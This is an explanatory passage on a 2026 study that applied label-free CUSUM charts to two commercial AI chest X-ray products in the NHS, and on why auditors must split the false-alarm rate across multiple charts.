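In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried CUSUM charts on two commercial AI products that read chest X-rays for the UK's National Health Service. Without using labels, the charts tracked how often each product reported a given finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. As with other monitoring without labels, a signal is only a reason to investigate.

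Because the study had a fixed length, Luis and colleagues could set an ordinary false-alarm rate. They simulated 5,000 stable runs for each finding and chose thresholds that gave a false alarm in about 5% of them. On 898 X-rays from one site, the charts signalled a change for four findings. But they used a separate chart for each finding, product and direction of change without adjusting for the number of charts, and they accept that some signals may be due to chance. Twenty independent charts with a 5% rate each would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so an auditor has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among charts as well as months.
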